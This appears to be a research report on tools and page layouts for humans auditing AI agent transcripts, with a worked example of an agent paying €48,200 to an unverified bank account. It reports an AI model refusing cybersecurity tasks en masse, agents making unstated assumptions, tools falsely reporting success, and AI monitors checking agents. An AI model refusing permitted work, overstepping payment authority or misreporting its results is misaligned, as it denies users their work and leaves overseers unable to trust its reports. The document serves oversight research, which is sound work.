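The LEDGER paper demonstrates the system on two sessions. In the first, an agent cleaned a set of hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its script crashed because a software package was missing. LEDGER's graph connected the crash to the repairs, the successful rerun and the checks that followed. A reviewer could start from the reported pattern, open the plot and tables behind it, and see how much data was missing.

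In the second session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent checked how the library's existing functions handled missing nodes only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. The finished code shows a single function, and the agent's final status reports one passing test run, but LEDGER showed the two stages separately and which test covered which behaviour.

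These examples show what a reviewer could find, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether LEDGER makes reviewers faster or more accurate. They also didn't test whether the same session produces the same graph twice, and leave that to future work.

### Tools for reading transcripts

Other tools help people search large collections of runs. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* presents Docent as a way to find broken tasks, faults in the software around the model, and unexpected behaviour. Zhang linked published examples of misbehaviour to the full transcripts in Docent, so readers can check the verdicts.

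*Inspect Scout* offers similar searches, using either fixed patterns or a model. It accepts transcripts from many sources, including Claude Code, and lets users compare the results with human labels. Meridian Labs built it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The institute's newer tool, Transect, focuses on a single run. According to *Transect* (2026), it numbers the agent's outputs in order and divides the run into phases, which a model labels from a fixed list. A reviewer can see, for instance, whether the agent's activity changed around the time the software compacted the agent's input, then open the transcript at that point. The fixed list constrains the model more than LEDGER's links do and makes runs easier to compare, but the model may mislabel an unexpected kind of activity.

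A company would probably want a tool like Docent or Inspect Scout to choose runs and another like Transect or LEDGER to check them.

The UK AI Security Institute has also shown how much simple counts can reveal. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. Researchers read some of the failed attempts, counted messages and tool calls across the whole set, and then searched for particular problems.

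One model, labelled B4, had transcripts about 800 messages long in roughly 30% of its attempts, and nearly all of its messages in them were refusals. It usually submitted these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. From the pass rate alone, B4 would have seemed unable to solve the tasks, when it often hadn't tried. Other models stopped partway through and gave the user instructions or asked for more information.

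The UK AI Security Institute recommends checking results by several methods, and its own experience supports this. Its researchers read transcripts to learn what to look for and used counts to measure how common it was. The model they used for searching was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read whole transcripts. They ran that model on only a subset of the transcripts and only spot-checked its results, so its percentages are rougher than the counts.

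### Experiments with different layouts

Few researchers have tested whether a better layout helps people check agents. Four small experiments, with 52 participants in total, compared a new layout with an existing one. In all four, the people who designed the new layout also ran the test.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done or why it had failed, half with VibeTrace and half with the agent's ordinary log. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to find information in two runs, one in its own interface and one in an existing dashboard. The study balanced the order and put the same kinds of information on both screens.

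In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) divided 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups. One group used a debugger that summarises each step and shows every change to the files, while the other read raw logs. Both groups answered questions about one run and looked for the bug that had caused two other runs to fail. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 technology workers web tasks that an agent had completed and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Their new layout added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

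| Layout tested | Time per question or task, new v. old | Correct answers, new v. old |
|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 44 v. 100 seconds | 95% v. 76% |
| AgentGUI | 90 v. 145 seconds | 93% v. 80% |
| AgentStepper, questions about a run | Fixed time limit | 67% v. 64% |
| AgentStepper, finding bugs | Fixed time limit | 60% v. 17% |
| Linked checklist | 221 v. 233 seconds | 77% v. 73% |

Better layouts clearly help people look things up, but the evidence that they help people judge whether an agent was right is weaker. VibeTrace's questions were multiple-choice and used short portions of runs, and one very low score with the old dashboard affected AgentGUI's accuracy result. The checklist made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but when people accepted a wrong answer, it raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

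AgentStepper's result on bugs is the most encouraging, although the sample was small, with six successes in 10 attempts against two in 12. In one of the failed runs, a tool had reported success without changing the code. The logs repeated the false report, but AgentStepper showed that the files hadn't changed. A reviewer of the castings payment faces a similar problem, because every tool there also reported success.

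An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests not putting a flowchart of the agent's steps first. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart, compared with 52% with a summary with citations and 65% with a checklist. Each design used different tasks, so these gaps are only approximate. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows mostly process.

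Other studies provide less comparative evidence. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) had six people look for errors in two failed runs, then observed how other people corrected agents. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked five researchers what they thought of a diagram of code repairs. The five found it easier to scan than raw logs, but the study did not measure their speed or accuracy.

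### A one-page review of the castings payment

These results favour a page that starts with what changed and puts the agent's account of its work further down. For the castings payment, with some invented details, it might look like this:

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the world | €48,200.00 left the company's bank account on 9 September 2026 at 10:44, for an account ending 4471. Nobody has asked the bank to recall it. The supplier database is unchanged. | Bank entry; payment call (step 9) |
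| Authority | An accounts clerk asked the agent to pay the week's invoices. Payment rule 12, version 4, allowed the call. No person reviewed it, and nobody gave the agent permission to change bank details. | Clerk's request; text of the rule |
| Departures from the task | The account differs from the one in the supplier database. The required telephone confirmation is missing. *Model's interpretation:* the agent treated a check on prices as a check on the payee. | Steps 5 and 7; call register |
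| Evidence | Email: account ending 4471. Database: account ending 0926. Sub-agent: compared quantities and prices only. | The original text at steps 3, 5 and 7 |
| Gaps in the record | The sub-agent's reasoning text was not captured. No numbered entries are missing. | List of entries |
| Full transcript | Run 7F3A | Opens at step 9 |

**Effects** come first because the damage may still be continuing, and a reviewer who reads only one line should know whether to call the bank. This information comes from the bank and the database because the agent's closing message might only repeat the success code. If a run changed 300 files, the page should list the irreversible changes and count the rest.

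Authority comes next because it affects how the reviewer interprets everything below. If the clerk had explicitly approved the new account, the mismatch with the database would be less alarming. The page also has to show the limits of the permission. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake "Allowed by rule 12" for approval of the payee, when the rule checked only the supplier and the amount.

**Departures from the task** include choices that the agent made without telling anyone. In six attempts at Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI monitors can find such choices, including unstated assumptions and deviations from instructions, and locate the evidence for them. At the manufacturer, fixed rules can detect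 the account mismatch and the missing telephone call. A model has to write the comment about the sub-agent, so the page labels it as an interpretation.

The evidence appears in its original words, with the two account numbers side by side so that a reviewer doesn't have to remember one while searching for the other. It should be on the page itself, not only behind a link, because people in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped more bad actions when the prompt showed the relevant earlier steps.

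The page lists **gaps** separately because a missing record doesn't necessarily mean that an event didn't happen. The manufacturer's software searched the call register and found no confirmation, so the missing call is a finding. The software never received the sub-agent's reasoning text, so a reviewer can't draw conclusions from the absence of that text. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study wanted a similar distinction between information the agent had failed to find and information that contradicted its answer.

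The transcript link opens at the payment and shows the steps before and after it. In that study, people who used the checklist returned to the full trace more often than people who used the other designs, partly because the checklist gave them too little context. Having to scroll down from step 1 would discourage reviewers from going back to the trace.

### When the summary replaces the evidence

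The main danger is that reviewers will read only the page. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a VibeTrace user opened three errors in a long run, then relied on the agent's closing summary to explain the cause instead of tracing the remaining steps. The summary seems to have been right, but the user would probably have relied on it even if it had been wrong. Before building the tool, Yan and colleagues interviewed developers who questioned whether summaries written by agents were reliable.

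Reviewers can also miss defects when they do open the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed one silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

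It would be a mistake to abandon summaries for this reason, since most reviewers won't read a long transcript in full anyway. But the company can reduce the damage a bad summary does:

- Software should fill in the effects, authority and gaps directly from captured records. A model's contributions should have a visible label and a link to each supporting step.
- The page shouldn't display an overall verdict or a row of green ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks on their checklist contributed to false confidence.
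- Before closing a case that involves an irreversible action, the reviewer should attach the original record that settled the question. For the castings payment, that could be the database result. "Looks fine" wouldn't be enough.
- A second person should regularly review a few runs from the full transcript without seeing the page. If that person finds something important that the page left out, the company should correct the page's rules.

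Nobody has tested this combination. Attaching a record could become a reflex, like clicking an approval prompt. The independent readings take time, but they are the most important safeguard because a reviewer who starts from the page can't easily notice what it omits.

### Measuring whether people use the record

A company can easily count how many runs its reviewers open, but that number reveals little about whether the audit trail helps them. Five other measures are more useful, and each has a weakness:

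| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a set question | Median time to answer, for example, "Where did the account number come from?" | A quick answer may be wrong, so the company must also count correct answers |
| Planted faults found | Share of seeded bad runs that reviewers identify | Someone who rejects every run finds them all, so false alarms matter too |
| Source records opened | Share of reviews in which the reader opens at least one original record | Opening a record isn't the same as understanding it |
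| Agreement between reviewers | How often two people who work separately reach the same verdict, corrected for chance | Both may make the same mistake |
| Decisions changed | Share of reviews after which the company does something it wouldn't otherwise have done | The share will be low if the agents behave well |

Agreement needs the correction because most runs are good, and two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

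*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 of the same 100 runs and agree on 86 of the 100. By chance, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers rejected only three of the same runs, so "86% agreement" makes them seem much more consistent than they are.

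The measures are most informative together. If 500 reviews changed no decisions, for instance, the share of planted faults that reviewers found would help show whether the agents were reliable or the reviewers careless. Changed decisions can be counted only if the software records what would have happened without a review, such as a payment being released or a case being closed.

### A trial of two layouts

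The manufacturer could compare the one-page review with a searchable transcript. For example, 24 reviewers could each check 40 runs, 20 in each layout, with a fault planted in six of each 20. The share of bad runs would then be 30%, close to the 27% in the earlier queue of 670 flagged runs. At 12 minutes a run, each reviewer would need eight hours, which the company should spread over several days.

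Each run should appear in both layouts, but no reviewer should see the same run twice. After reviewers have practiced with both layouts, half should begin with the page and half with the transcript. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, both layouts must give access to the same information. Otherwise the trial would test the extra information as well as the layout.

In two of the six faulty runs, the page should omit the fault or describe it wrongly, for example by stating that the sub-agent verified the payee. These runs test for the main danger, which is that reviewers rely on the summary instead of checking the evidence. If they find such faults with the transcript but miss them with the page, that is happening. Reviewers should also rate their confidence in each verdict, because the page might make them more confident in their mistakes without changing how many they make.

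The trial would produce 144 reviews of faulty runs in each layout. If people found 60% of the faults with the transcript and 75% with the page, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points. For the runs with misleading pages, there would be only 48 reviews per layout and the margin would be about 20 points, so the trial would detect only a large effect. Differences between reviewers could widen both margins.

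A company with three reviewers could instead add three planted faults a day to their normal queue and alternate the layouts. The company would need nearly five months to collect as many reviews of faulty runs.

The company should decide in advance what result would justify switching to the page. A reasonable rule is to adopt it if reviewers find more of the faults, don't raise more false alarms, and don't do clearly worse when the page is misleading. If the page saves time but doesn't improve accuracy, the company could still adopt it and use the time saved to review more runs.
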